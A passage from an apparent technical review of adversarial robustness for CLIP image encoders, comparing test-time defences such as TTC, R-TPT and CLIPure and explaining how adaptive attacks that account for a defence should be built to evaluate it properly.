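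| Defence | ImageNet, clean → attacked (%) | CIFAR-10, clean → attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1 → 0.6 | 93.4 → 1.1 |
| TTC | 54.7 → 35.8 | 94.1 → 18.4 |
| TTE | 71.5 → 32.4 | 92.3 → 47.0 |
| R-TPT | 71.2 → 60.0 | 90.2 → 82.1 |
| BaP | 65.9 → 60.7 | 93.2 → 53.7 |

Figures for test-time defences, such as R-TPT's 60.0%, can't be read in the same way as those for TeCoA or FARE, because a test-time defence adds steps that an ordinary attack on CLIP doesn't take into account. R-TPT's result therefore doesn't show that an unmodified encoder can become far more robust without training.

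### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack uses full knowledge of the defence. An ordinary white-box attack on a fine-tuned encoder is already adaptive, because the encoder's weights are the whole defence. The AutoAttack and APGD results for TeCoA, FARE, AdvFLYP, the hierarchical method and TRAG therefore all come from adaptive attacks. An attack with full knowledge can still be too weak, as TGA-ZSR's results under PGD show.

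TTC's results assume that the attacker has the encoder's weights and gradients but doesn't know about the counterattack. The attacker looks for an image that fools $\phi$, and the user then classifies a different image. An attacker who knows about TTC would look for an image that is still misclassified after the counterattack:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(x'+\delta_{\text{TTC}}(x')\big),$$

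where $\ell$ is the classification loss and $\delta_{\text{TTC}}(x')$ the perturbation that TTC would add. Because $\delta_{\text{TTC}}$ depends on $x'$, the attacker has to differentiate through the counterattack's own gradient steps. Xing and colleagues suggest approximating them with a single step from random noise $\delta_0$:

$$\delta_{\text{TTC}}(x')\approx\delta_0+\eta\,\nabla_\delta\|\phi(x'+\delta_0)-\phi(x')\|,$$

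where $\eta$ is the step size. They write that PGD on this objective may break the defence, but report no robust accuracy against it.

A thorough test would need more than this approximation. The user's noise is random, so the attacker should average the gradient over many draws of $\delta_0$. If TTC's code uses the sign of the gradient, the attacker also needs to replace the sign function with a smooth one, because its derivative is zero almost everywhere. An attacker could also exploit the threshold by adding a term to the loss that keeps $\tau$ above 0.2, so that TTC stops after adding noise, and looking for an image that stays misclassified under that noise. Random noise alone restored only 1% or 2% of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so this could be enough to defeat TTC.

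Francesco Croce and colleagues tested several test-time defences for supervised classifiers in 2022 and found that none significantly improved on the underlying network once the attacks took the defence into account. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that TTC may have the same weakness. Like TTC, *FPT-Noise* assumes an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, so neither method's gains show robustness to an attacker who does. Running C&W or AutoAttack, as *Diversifying Counterattacks* does, is an adaptive test only if the attacks target the complete system, including the defence.

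CLIPure, which alters the embedding instead of the image, is easier to analyse. One version moves the image embedding $u$ towards $b$, the text embedding of a prompt that names no class. The result has the form $u'=\alpha u+\beta b$, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ positive, so the true class's lead over rival $k$ becomes

$$u'\cdot(w_y-w_k)=\alpha\,u\cdot(w_y-w_k)+\beta\,b\cdot(w_y-w_k).$$

For given $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the second term depends only on the prompts. It can restore the right label only when it happens to favour the true class. An attacker who knows the method can account for this offset and push the embedding slightly further past the decision boundary.
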